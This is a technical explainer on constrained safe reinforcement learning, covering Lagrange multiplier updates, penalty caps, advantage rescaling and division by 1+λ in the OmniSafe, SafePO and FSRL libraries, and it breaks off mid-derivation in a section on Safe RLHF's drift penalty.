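# Multiplier Clipping and Cost Rescaling in Safe Reinforcement Learning Code

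## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a penalty cap is

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm such as a robot entering a forbidden zone or a car hitting an obstacle. The simplest way to use the cost is to subtract a fixed multiple of it from the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on the cost and raises the penalty until the agent stays within that limit. Code that implements this method may also cap or rescale the penalty, often to keep training stable, so the penalty may be bounded in the code even though the theory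 sets no bound.

### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. Let J_R(π) stand for the total reward that policy π earns on average, and J_C(π) for its average total cost. The problem is then to

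maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, discount both totals, so that later steps count for less. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use plain sums over an episode in their experiments. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, is a suite of simulated robot tasks in which a step has a cost of 1 by default if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Stooke and colleagues ran one of these tasks with d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy stays within the limit if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. The limit applies only to the average, so nine episodes with no unsafe steps and a tenth with 250 would satisfy it.

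### Why a bounded penalty fails

Suppose an act gains the agent a reward g and causes harm with probability p, and the penalty for the harm is at most M. The act's expected value is then at least g − pM, which is positive whenever g exceeds pM, however severe the harm is.

Reward clipping is a familiar example of such a bound. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven video games whose scores differed widely in scale. They set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for every game, and they acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later work usually describes the rule as clipping to the interval [−1, 1], which gives the same result when scores are whole numbers.

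Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that is worth 0.05 in saved time but causes an accident once in a hundred attempts, and the designer scores an accident at −1,000. Without clipping, the shortcut is worth 0.05 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.95 on average, so training discourages it. With clipping, the accident counts as −1 and the shortcut is worth 0.05 − 0.01 = +0.04, so training encourages it. The value would stay positive for any accident probability below 5%. Clipping also applies to each step separately, so an act that earns a reward of 1 on each of three steps outweighs an accident that is certain to happen.

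### The case for a constraint

A fixed penalty of 6 would have been enough to deter the shortcut, since 0.01 × 6 is more than 0.05. But the designer would have needed to know the gain and the accident probability beforehand to work this out. This difficulty is the first half of Ray and colleagues' argument for constraints. A designer can write down a safety requirement, but no formula converts it into the right penalty, and the designer can't check whether a penalty meets the requirement without running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior; if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. The second half of the argument is that even a trade-off that produces a safe final policy does not address safety during training, which matters if the agent learns in the real world.

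OpenAI's announcement of its *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, tested how hard it can be to find a suitable penalty weight. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none met the target. When they learned the weight instead, 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes for its updates. They concede that a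 finer search might have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment shows that the search can be hard but does not show that fixed weights must fail. To show that every fixed weight can fail, they minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. With a weight below 1 on sin x, the penalized solution breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, the solution is x = 0, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. No weight yields the correct solution, x = arcsin ε.

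The evidence from RL is more mixed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned multiplier with a tuned fixed one in five environments and finds similar returns (0.832 against 0.831 in one environment, 286.4 against 274.4 in another). But the fixed multiplier had to be tuned. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 10, and in one environment no tested value satisfied the selection rule. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on visual input, a fixed cost deduction did not guarantee staying under the limit. A learned multiplier kept costs close to the limit, but often had the lowest rewards of the methods compared.

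Another objection, unrelated to tuning, is that someone must still write the cost function, and a mistake there can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that a prohibition such as not hitting people carries over between tasks, unlike a reward for assembling a particular widget. That is plausible, but it leaves open how finely the cost measures harm, and a cost of 0 or 1 measures it very coarsely.

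### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over λ. If a policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive and a larger λ always lowers L, so λ can grow without bound while the violation lasts.

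In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy with λ held constant. Since d is a constant too, this step amounts to maximizing J_R − λJ_C, which is ordinary RL with a penalty. It then measures the cost of the policy and adjusts the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe RL algorithms, gives the updates in this order; Stooke and colleagues adjust the multiplier first. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is simply the case η = 0, in which the multiplier never leaves its starting value.

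In the shortcut example, suppose each accident has a cost of 1 and the agent takes the shortcut 1,000 times an episode, for an expected cost of 10. With d = 1 and η = 0.1, each update adds 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 to λ. After six updates λ is 5.4 and the shortcut is worth 0.05 − 5.4 × 0.01 = −0.004, so taking it now lowers the agent's penalized reward. The turning point, λ = 5, is the required multiplier λ*, the smallest weight on cost at which breaking the limit no longer raises the penalized reward. The updates don't require anyone to know λ* in advance. λ* also depends on units. As Stooke and colleagues note, multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy the same but makes λ* ten times larger. Under suitable conditions λ* has a finite upper bound, but a designer seldom knows λ* itself.

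Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that constraints resolve both of their problems with fixed penalties, including the one about safety during training. Their argument has held up less well for safety during training than for the other problem. A year later, Stooke and colleagues reported that policies often break the limit during training, with costs overshooting and then oscillating, because λ responds only after violations have accumulated. Proofs that the method converges to the best policy within the limit have relied on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, so many policies can violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In the cos x example, plain alternation does not converge at all, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier's movement to reach the answer. The multiplier also still needs tuning. According to OmniSafe's page, a large starting λ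 or a large step size can lower the reward, and small ones can let violations through.

### Advantages and proximal policy optimization

An action's reward advantage A_R is how much more total reward it brings than the policy's average in that state, and its cost advantage A_C is the same quantity for cost. In constrained RL, the algorithm makes an action more likely if its combined advantage, A_R − λA_C, is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a policy that seldom takes the shortcut, the shortcut has A_R near 0.05 and A_C near 0.01, so its combined advantage is about +0.03 at λ = 2 and about −0.004 at λ = 5.4.

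Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses advantages to update a policy while discouraging large changes. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy and makes several passes over it. For each action, it computes the ratio r of the new probability to the old one and maximizes the smaller of rA and clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. With that ε, the objective stops improving once an action with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as before, or one with a negative advantage is 0.8 times as likely. Without the clip, repeated passes often changed the policy destructively. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version without clipping averaged −0.39 and the version with ε = 0.2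 averaged 0.82. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not bound the ratio or guarantee safety.

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO trained on the combined advantage with a learned multiplier. It remains a standard baseline, for example in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL. PPO's own clip applies to changes in action probabilities during one round of training. It does not bound λ or the advantages, so it is not a penalty cap in the sense used here.

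### What a cap can bound

Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] puts an upper limit on several quantities at once. In a constrained algorithm, a code change may limit only one of them, so it helps to distinguish them.

The **weight of cost relative to reward**, or effective multiplier, is the number of units of reward that one unit of cost offsets, measured in the original units after accounting for all rescaling. In the shortcut example λ* is 5, so if the effective multiplier cannot rise above 4, taking the shortcut still gives a higher net return however long training runs. A ceiling on the effective multiplier fails in exactly the same way as the bounded penalty, with M replaced by the ceiling times the cost of the harm.

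The size of the combined advantage also determines how strongly an update pushes the policy. Dividing it by ten for every action turns −0.004 into −0.0004. The update still pushes the policy away from the shortcut, but more weakly, and the ranking of actions does not change. Limiting only the size of the signal therefore does not make harmful actions advantageous. It can slow the response to a violation, which matters when the policy should be safe during training as well as at the end.

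A training signal reflects severity if a worse harm draws a larger penalty than a mild one. Clipping can remove such differences in size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where clipping turns a reward of 1,600 points for eating a ghost into 1. The agent then learns to collect rewards often instead of collecting a large sum, which can lead to a qualitatively different way of playing. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) also notes that the agent can't distinguish a clipped reward of 1,000 from a reward of 1. Constrained RL can lose this information even without a cap. Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for every unsafe step, so a light touch and a hard crash count equally, whatever the value of λ. If their costs were 1 and 100, λ would multiply both by the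 same factor, and the crash would keep a hundred times the weight.

Three steps in the code could affect these quantities. A multiplier cap keeps λ at or below a chosen number Λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a cap by solving for the multiplier between 0 and a maximum value. Division by 1+λ changes the combined advantage to (A_R − λA_C)/(1+λ). Stooke and colleagues adopted this step because a large λ can otherwise change the policy too much. Standardizing subtracts the batch mean from the reward advantages and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same for the cost advantages. OmniSafe has a separate setting for each. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar step, normalizing reward and cost separately within groups before combining them.

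## What the source code of the main libraries does

The theory specifies two updates, one for the policy and one for λ. To implement them, a programmer must also choose which cost figure to use in updating λ, how fast λ changes, whether it has a maximum, and how to scale the advantages before combining them. The main libraries make these choices differently. In the three PyTorch libraries described below, PPO-Lagrangian does not cap λ by default, although some related algorithms do, so the common summary that the main libraries all cap λ is inaccurate.

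Source code shows what a program computes from given inputs. It does not show how much a step affects the trained agent, because that depends on the sizes of the rewards, costs and advantages during training. A default value in the code may also differ from the value used in a particular experiment, since a configuration file can override it.

### The libraries

Safety Gym contains only environments. The algorithms that Ray and colleagues trained in it, including PPO-Lagrangian, are in a separate repository called safety-starter-agents. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, date that repository to 2019 and report that it has not been updated since its release and still depends on a deprecated version of TensorFlow. According to SourcePulse's summary, *safety-starter-agents*, OpenAI has archived the repository, whose version of PPO lacks the observation and reward normalization that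 other versions include. The summary does not cover the multiplier or the advantages, so it does not show whether the 2019 code limits or rescales either one.

Ji and colleagues at Peking University wrote OmniSafe partly to replace that code, and it spreads each algorithm over several shared classes. SafePO, a second library from the same university, keeps each algorithm in a single file so that users can read it from top to bottom, according to its introductory file, *Safe Policy Optimization*. FSRL, a separate library, builds on Tianshou, a general RL library. Stooke and colleagues wrote their own code in rlpyt, another general library, and both OmniSafe and FSRL contain new versions of their multiplier update.

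The table compares the PPO-Lagrangian code in the three PyTorch libraries.

| | OmniSafe | SafePO | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Stable documentation build; source files dated 2022–2023 | Documentation and introductory file, undated | Development build, undated |
| Multiplier cap | Optional; none by default | None in the documented example | None |
| Division by 1+λ | Yes | Yes | Yes by default; users can switch it off |
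| Reward advantages | Standardized over the whole batch, if the setting is on | A "standardization" setting, on by default | Standardized in each minibatch by default |
| Cost advantages | Centered only, if the setting is on | A "standardization" setting, on by default | Standardized in each minibatch by default |
| Update of λ | Any PyTorch optimizer, chosen by name; input is the mean episode cost before rescaling | Adam; input is the cost of current episodes | PID controller; input is the cost recorded during training |
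| PPO's ratio limit | Acts on the combined advantage | Acts on the combined advantage | Acts on the reward term only |

### Which cost drives λ

Programmers often wrap an environment in code that changes observations, rewards or costs before the algorithm receives them. If this wrapper rescales the cost, OmniSafe still uses the original cost to update λ. At each step, it adds the stored value `original_cost` to the episode's total, or the ordinary cost if no such value exists. The total is therefore in the same units as the designer's limit d. However, OmniSafe computes the cost advantages from the rescaled cost.

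If a wrapper divides every cost by 10, the episode cost of 10 in the shortcut example still exceeds the limit of 1 by the same amount, so λ rises as before. But the shortcut's cost advantage is now 0.001 instead of 0.01, so λ has to pass 50 instead of 5 before the shortcut is no longer worth taking. An uncapped λ can still reach 50, but it takes about ten times as long. A cap of 20 would be high enough without the wrapper but too low with it.

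The episode total also differs from the cost advantage in that OmniSafe discounts future costs only in the advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm 100 steps after an action has about 37% of its full weight in that action's advantage, but it counts in full when the code compares the episode's cost with d.

Before each policy update, the code takes the mean of the logged episode costs. OmniSafe registers this figure with a window of 50 entries, which suggests an average over the last 50 finished episodes, although the documentation describes it as the average cost of the epoch (one round of data collection and training). If a round contains 20 episodes, such a window covers two and a half rounds, so λ responds partly to the behavior of earlier policies. The window smooths out noise but adds some of the delay that Stooke and colleagues blamed for overshooting.

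SafePO also updates λ once per epoch from the cost of current episodes. It has separate settings for normalizing observations, rewards and costs, but the wrapper in its documentation normalizes only observations. With that wrapper, λ and the cost advantages are both computed from the environment's unnormalized costs. SafePO's developers found that normalizing observations consistently helped, but normalizing rewards did not always help, particularly in two tasks that limit a simulated robot's speed. FSRL passes the cost from its training statistics to the multiplier just before updating the policy.

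### How λ rises, and whether it stops

In OmniSafe, a class called `Lagrange` holds the multiplier λ. It computes the loss −λ(J_C − d), takes one optimizer step to reduce it, and then clips λ to the range from 0 to an upper bound. The upper bound is `None` by default, in both the code and the reference documentation, which leaves only the floor at 0. A comment in the code gives the intended range as 0 to infinity. PPO-Lagrangian passes its configuration settings to this class, so a user can add a cap. The existence of this option may explain the belief that the library caps λ.

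The documentation gives the update as λ ← λ + η(J_C − d), the formula from the theory. That formula is correct only for plain gradient descent, and OmniSafe accepts any optimizer that PyTorch offers. SafePO uses Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Its documented example starts λ at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, a limit of 25 and an episode cost of 50. Plain gradient descent would add 0.035 × 25 = 0.875 to λ, while Adam's first step adds about 0.035. If the episode cost were 500, plain gradient descent would add about 16.6, and Adam would still add about 0.035.

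With Adam, λ rises at nearly the same speed whether the agent exceeds the limit slightly or enormously. SafePO's default training run has 10 million steps in rounds of 20,000, which allows at most 500 updates of λ. Under a constant violation and with a step size of 0.035, λ would finish near 500 × 0.035 = 17.5. If λ had to reach 50 to deter an act, given how the code scales the advantages, the agent would still benefit from the act when training ended. Unlike a true cap, this limit disappears with more training or a larger step size, but the result could look much the same to a user who runs the defaults once.

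FSRL computes λ with a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in engineering for holding a quantity at a target. Let e be the excess of cost over the limit. The code sets

λ = max(0, 0.05e + 0.0005I + 0.1D),

where I is the running sum of past excesses, with a floor at 0, and D is the increase in e since the last update, or 0 if e has fallen. There is no upper limit on any term. If a user sets the first and last coefficients to 0, the formula reduces exactly to the update from the theory, with η = 0.0005.

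FSRL's default coefficients produce a sharp first response and then a slow build-up. With a cost of 50 and a limit of 25, the first update gives λ = 1.25 + 0.0125 + 2.5 = 3.7625. If the cost stays at 50, D drops to 0 and the second update gives only 1.275. λ then gains 0.0125 per update and reaches 5 at the 300th. With an excess of 1 instead of 25, this would take 9,900 updates. Adam with SafePO's step size would take λ to 5 in about 143 updates for either excess. Both libraries let λ grow without limit, but FSRL's controller responds much more slowly to a small, persistent violation.

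### A maximum that depends on other settings

OmniSafe's own PID class has a setting called `penalty_max`, which it applies only if two switches, `sum_norm` and `diff_norm`, are both off. Judging by its name and by Stooke and colleagues' method, `sum_norm` turns on division by 1+λ. If so, a user who turns it on gets a λ with no upper limit, whatever the value of `penalty_max`. OmniSafe's class is a later version of Stooke and colleagues' controller, so it is not conclusive evidence about their rlpyt code.

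If `diff_norm` is on, the class holds λ between 0 and 1. The effect of this bound depends on how the algorithm combines the advantages, which happens outside the class. With the usual combination, A_R − λA_C, a unit of cost could never offset more than one unit of reward, so the shortcut, which takes a multiplier of 5 to deter, would always be worth taking. With the weighted average (1−λ)A_R − λA_C, the weight of cost relative to reward is λ/(1−λ), which has no upper limit as λ approaches 1. The shortcut would stop being worth taking once λ passed 5/6.

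The documentation of this class has other errors. Its equation adds the controller's output to the previous λ, but the code replaces the previous λ with that output. The entry for Stooke and colleagues' paper also lists the wrong authors.

Caps are easier to find outside PPO-Lagrangian. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) controls how far each update moves the policy, as measured by KL divergence. OmniSafe's FOCOPS uses the same `Lagrange` class and the same division as PPO-Lagrangian, so it has a cap only if its configuration sets one. FSRL's FOCOPS agent has a cap by default, with a multiplier, ν, that starts at 0.01 and has a maximum of 2. The agent normalizes advantages by default, so this maximum can correspond to a larger or smaller weight in the original units. Without normalization, the agent would still gain from the shortcut at a multiplier of 2.

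SafePO's version of another algorithm, Constrained Update Projection (CUP), may have a much lower cap. In *Issues about cup*, a report about a run in September 2025, the user GoodEureka puts it at 0.2. The configuration GoodEureka posted includes a starting value and a step size for λ but no maximum. If the report is right, the cap is probably set in the algorithm's own code, where someone who checks only the configuration would miss it.

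### What happens to the advantages

Before OmniSafe combines the reward and cost advantages, it standardizes the reward advantages over the whole batch, adding 0.00000001 to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. It only subtracts the batch mean from the cost advantages. Yet according to the function's documentation, "the same trick is applied to the advantages of the cost", and the name and description of the setting that controls this step also refer to standardizing. No comment in the code explains the difference, so it could be deliberate or an oversight.

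FSRL standardizes both the reward and the cost advantages. It does this separately for each minibatch, the small part of a batch that the optimizer processes at one time, so the divisor changes between minibatches within a single round of training. FSRL doesn't add a small number to the standard deviation, so the code would divide zero by zero if all the cost advantages in a minibatch were identical. This is unlikely when a neural network supplies the estimates.

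The same value of λ can have different effects in OmniSafe and FSRL. Suppose the reward advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 10, the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and an action lies one standard deviation above the mean on each. Its reward advantage becomes 1 in both libraries, while its cost advantage becomes 0.5 in OmniSafe and 1 in FSRL, ignoring differences between minibatches. With λ = 1, the combined advantage before division is +0.5 in OmniSafe, which encourages the action, and 0 in FSRL, which neither encourages nor discourages it. With λ = 1.5, it is +0.25 in OmniSafe and −0.5 in FSRL. Comparing the two libraries' logged multipliers, or caps on those multipliers, would therefore be misleading.

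SafePO is harder to place on this scale. It lists two settings, both on by default, which are described there as toggling standardization, one for reward advantages and one for cost advantages. But OmniSafe, from the same university, has a setting with nearly the same name that only centers the costs, so the name alone is weak evidence of what SafePO's settings do.

### The division and PPO's ratio limit

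All three libraries divide by 1+λ, a step that Stooke and colleagues introduced to keep a large multiplier from changing the policy too much. OmniSafe computes (A_R − λA_C)/(1+λ) in a function whose documentation gives the formula correctly. However, the documentation of the update that calls this function omits the division from the policy loss, so someone who read only that description would conclude that the signal grows in proportion to λ. SafePO's example does the same calculation in two lines, first subtracting λA_C from A_R and then dividing by 1+λ.

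FSRL allows several constraints, each with its own multiplier, and divides the whole loss by 1 plus the sum of the multipliers. With multipliers of 4 and 5, for example, it divides the loss by 10, and the weights on the reward, first cost and second cost stay in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5. Users can switch this rescaling off, in which case the code multiplies the loss by 1.

The libraries differ mainly in the order of the remaining steps. OmniSafe forms the combined advantage before it calculates the policy loss, so PPO's clipping of the probability ratio applies to reward and cost together. FSRL applies the clipping only to the reward term. Its cost term is the unclipped ratio times the cost advantage times λ.

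An action with A_R = 2 and A_C = 1 after any rescaling, at λ = 1, has a positive combined advantage, so both libraries begin by making it more likely. In OmniSafe, the objective stops improving once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. In FSRL, the reward term also stops improving at that point, but the cost term still pushes the probability down, so the code starts to undo any increase beyond 1.2 times. If the reward advantage is 0.5 instead, the combined advantage is negative and both libraries make the action less likely. OmniSafe stops doing so once the probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value, while FSRL continues below that point.

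FSRL's arrangement therefore lets the penalty change the policy more within a single round of training. This also applies in the opposite direction, so an action with a cost advantage of −1 and no effect on reward keeps gaining probability past the point where OmniSafe would stop. FSRL does end the round's passes over the data early if its estimate of the KL divergence averages more than 0.03, which is 1.5 times the default target. OmniSafe has a similar option. These mechanisms affect how far the policy can move in one round, but none of them caps λ.

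Gradient clipping shrinks an update if its overall size exceeds a chosen maximum. OmniSafe offers this as an option, SafePO sets the maximum to 40 by default, and the PPO-Lagrangian class in FSRL leaves it off. Clipping shrinks the contributions of reward and cost by the same factor, so it prevents a very large λ from producing a very large update without reducing the weight of cost relative to reward.

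### Severity and the cost function

Safety Gym's default tasks treat a crash and a touch alike because the environment sets each step's cost to 0 or 1 before the algorithm receives it, not because of any of these steps. Clipping such costs to the interval [−1, 1], as the Atari agents did with rewards, would not change them. OmniSafe adds them up to get the number of unsafe steps in the episode, and λ rises when that number is too high. A crash therefore counts as worse than a touch only if it lasts longer, for example if the robot stays against the obstacle for 30 steps instead of one.

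A designer can also restore the difference between light contact and a crash by splitting the costs instead of grading them. A CMDP, as Ray and colleagues define it, can have several cost functions, each with its own limit, so the limit for crashes could be far stricter than the one for light contact. FSRL supports this directly, with a separate controller for each constraint. If the multiplier for contact settled at 1 and the one for crashes rose to 8, the combined signal would be (A_R − A_contact − 8A_crash)/10, and the extra weight on crashes would be set during training rather than by the designer. The `Lagrange` class in OmniSafe holds one limit and one multiplier, so a user would have to add a second instance and combine the results to do the same.

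## Mathematical analysis: dividing the combined advantage by 1+λ

Stooke and colleagues introduced the division by 1+λ because a large λ can make policy updates too large and destabilize learning. The undivided update contains λ times the cost gradient, so this term is 99 times as large at λ = 99 as at λ = 1. Dividing by 1+λ keeps the size of the update roughly constant, and all three libraries now do this by default. Stooke and colleagues applied the division in all their experiments, including the baselines with the traditional multiplier update, so their results do not show how the same runs would have gone without it.

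### The weights on reward and cost

The division gives reward and cost one weight each:

(A_R − λA_C)/(1+λ) = [1/(1+λ)] A_R − [λ/(1+λ)] A_C.

Both weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of A_R and −A_C. Its absolute value therefore cannot exceed the larger of |A_R| and |A_C|.

| λ | Weight on reward, 1/(1+λ) | Weight on cost, λ/(1+λ) | Cost weight ÷ reward weight |
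|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

As λ grows, the weight on cost stays below 1 and the weight on reward shrinks toward 0. The ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight is always λ, so the division does not cap the effective multiplier. At λ = 99, for example, one unit of cost offsets 99 units of reward.

Dividing by 1+λ also leaves the best policy for a given λ unchanged. The factor 1/(1+λ) is positive and the same for every policy, so multiplying J_R − λJ_C by it preserves the ranking of policies. Stooke and colleagues write this as an identity between two maximization problems. The identity does not cover how the policy and λ change during training. The code updates λ from the undivided excess of cost over the limit, so if the division slows the policy's response, the violation lasts longer and λ climbs higher.

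Stooke and colleagues also call the weight on cost, λ/(1+λ), u. A plot of u can look like a plot of a capped multiplier, but u = 0.999 means λ = 999. They left adjusting u directly to future work. Equal steps in u would change λ by very different amounts. Raising u from 0.50 to 0.51 raises λ from 1 to about 1.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises λ from 49 to 99.

Dividing by 1+λ limits the strength of the correction. At λ = 0, the signal in favor of the shortcut is +0.05. At λ = 99, the undivided signal against it is −0.94, and the divided signal is −0.0094. No value of λ can take the divided signal below −0.01, which is the shortcut's cost advantage with its sign reversed. The push away from the shortcut is therefore at most a fifth as strong as the original push toward it, because the required multiplier is 5. For an act with a required multiplier of 50, it would be at most a fiftieth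 as strong. The correction has the right sign in both cases, but the agent may unlearn the act more slowly than it learned it.

### How the optimizer changes the effect

How much this weakening affects the policy depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient ascent, dividing the signal by 1+λ is the same as dividing the learning rate by 1+λ, so at λ = 99 each step is a hundredth of its undivided length. This slows learning even for actions that have no effect on cost, whose signal shrinks from A_R to A_R/100. For a robot that has to learn both to walk and to avoid obstacles, learning to walk would be 100 times slower while λ stayed at 99.

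A comparison by Stooke and colleagues fits this account. In a task with a four-legged robot, a large step size for the multiplier update made u swing between its extremes. Costs stayed under control, but long-term returns fell. A smaller step size combined with a proportional term kept u relatively steady, which they say let the agent learn from reward at every iteration. When u is close to 1, the weight on reward is close to 0, so learning from reward nearly stops. Both runs divided by 1+λ, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the division from that of the swings in λ.

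While λ is constant, Adam cancels nearly all of the division, because a constant factor drops out when Adam divides by the gradient's recent size. The cancellation is not exact because Adam adds a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. When λ changes, Adam's running average of recent sizes lags behind, so the step length changes too. Suppose one component of the gradient has held steady and then grows tenfold because λ has jumped. With Adam's usual decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999, the steps grow to about five times their normal length within 20 steps and are still about 25% too long after 1,000. If the component later shrinks tenfold because λ has dropped, the steps are still only about a sixth of their normal length after 1,000. Dividing by 1+λ removes much of this disturbance by keeping the gradient at a similar size.

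λ is seldom constant for as long as Adam's memory lasts. Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch, without splitting it, between one update of λ and the next, so 1,000 steps would span 125 values of λ. Their equations assume plain gradient descent, and their list of training settings gives a learning rate of 0.0001 without naming the optimizer. The instability they describe follows directly from their equations, but with Adam it would arise mainly when λ moves quickly.

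Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, cancels the division exactly. In its Lagrangian form, as OmniSafe gives it, the algorithm maximizes J_R − λJ_C while keeping the new policy within a distance δ of the old one. The usual approximate solution changes the parameters by

√(2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient and the matrix H measures how fast the distance grows as the parameters change. Dividing g by 1+λ makes H⁻¹g smaller by that factor and the square root larger by the same factor. The step has the same length and direction either way, so a TRPO user gains nothing from the division and loses nothing.

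Gradient-norm clipping can reduce or remove the effect of dividing by 1+λ, depending on which gradients exceed the maximum. At λ = 99, SafePO's default maximum of 40 shortens an undivided gradient of length 500 to 40. The divided gradient has length 5 and passes unchanged, so the undivided version moves the policy eight times as far. The two versions would be identical after clipping if both exceeded 40, and would still differ by the full factor of 100 if neither did. A user who already clips gradients therefore has some protection against a large λ, and adding the division can make steps smaller still.

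Dividing by 1+λ does not change PPO's ratio limit, which does not depend on the size of the advantage. But one very large step can raise an action's probability from 1.1 to 2 times its old value before the limit has any effect. Smaller steps make such jumps less likely. With plain gradient ascent and a high λ, the steps may also be too small for the policy to get near the limit in the few passes over the data.

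All these cancellations require the division to apply to the whole gradient. In Stooke and colleagues' network, the parts that estimate future reward and cost share parameters with the policy, and their algorithm divides only the policy's gradient. Without the division, a large λ could make the policy's gradient far outweigh the gradients that train those estimates in the shared parameters. Adam would not correct this imbalance, because it rescales the sum of the gradients rather than each one separately.

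### Where the division creates a cap

If a term that is not divided by 1+λ also influences which actions the policy prefers, the division limits how far cost can outweigh that term. The usual example is the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many actions, to keep it exploring. PPO code commonly adds this bonus to the loss as a separate term with its own coefficient, as in the implementation that forum user mgerstgrasser quotes in *Entropy Regularization in PG?*. OmniSafe's reference page *The Lagrange Algorithms* describes a function that receives only the two advantages and divides their combination, so a bonus added afterwards keeps its full weight.

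Let α be the weight of the entropy bonus. After the division, cost has a weight of λ/(1+λ), which is always below 1, so the ratio of cost's weight to entropy's stays below 1/α. With α = 0.01 and λ = 99, cost has a weight of 0.99, reward 0.01 and entropy 0.01. Cost outweighs entropy by 99 to 1, close to the limit of 100 to 1, while reward, which outweighed entropy by 100 to 1 at λ = 0, now has the same weight as entropy. Multiplying all three weights by 1+λ returns them to the original units, where reward has a weight of 1, cost λ and entropy α(1+λ). Raising λ therefore makes the agent more averse to cost and more inclined to act at random.

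This can put the cost limit out of reach. Suppose the agent decides separately at each of its 1,000 opportunities whether to take the shortcut, which brings g = 0.05 in reward and c = 0.01 in expected cost. The probability p that maximizes the divided objective plus the bonus satisfies

ln(p/(1−p)) = (g − λc) / (α(1+λ)).

With α = 0.01, the right-hand side is 5 at λ = 0, so the agent takes the shortcut 99% of the time. As λ grows, the right-hand side falls toward −c/α = −1, so p stays above 26.9%. The agent therefore has at least about 2.7 accidents per episode against a limit of 1, and λ keeps rising indefinitely. Without the division, the right-hand side would be 5 − λ, and λ = 7.2 would reduce p to 10% and accidents to 1 per episode.

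The penalty is bounded in the original sense, but the bound limits the weight of cost relative to randomness, not relative to reward. Its effect depends heavily on units. If the designer scored each accident as 10 and raised the limit to 10, the task would be the same in substance, but −c/α would be −10 and a large λ could push p below 0.01%. Setting α to 0.004 would also solve the problem, since p could then fall to about 7.6%. The cap therefore does harm when the bonus is large compared with the cost of a single action, which is most likely when the harm is rare and each risky act adds little to the expected cost.

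### The penalty for drift in Safe RLHF

In one case from language-model training, the designers keep one term's weight constant on purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. A reward model trained on human comparisons of responses scores the finished response. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) adds a cost model that scores harmfulness and requires the average cost to stay below a limit. It trains the language model with PPO and a learned multiplier.

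RLHF also penalizes the model for drifting away from a frozen earlier version, the reference model. For each token the penalty is β times k, where k is the logarithm of the token's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The average of k, summed over a response, is the KL divergence between the two models. *Safe RLHF* charges half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost, and its appendix gives the coming division by 1+λ as the reason. With r for the reward score and c for the cost score, the two halves combine as

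[(r − βk/2) − λ(c + βk/2)] / (1+λ) = (r − λc)/(1+λ) − βk/2.

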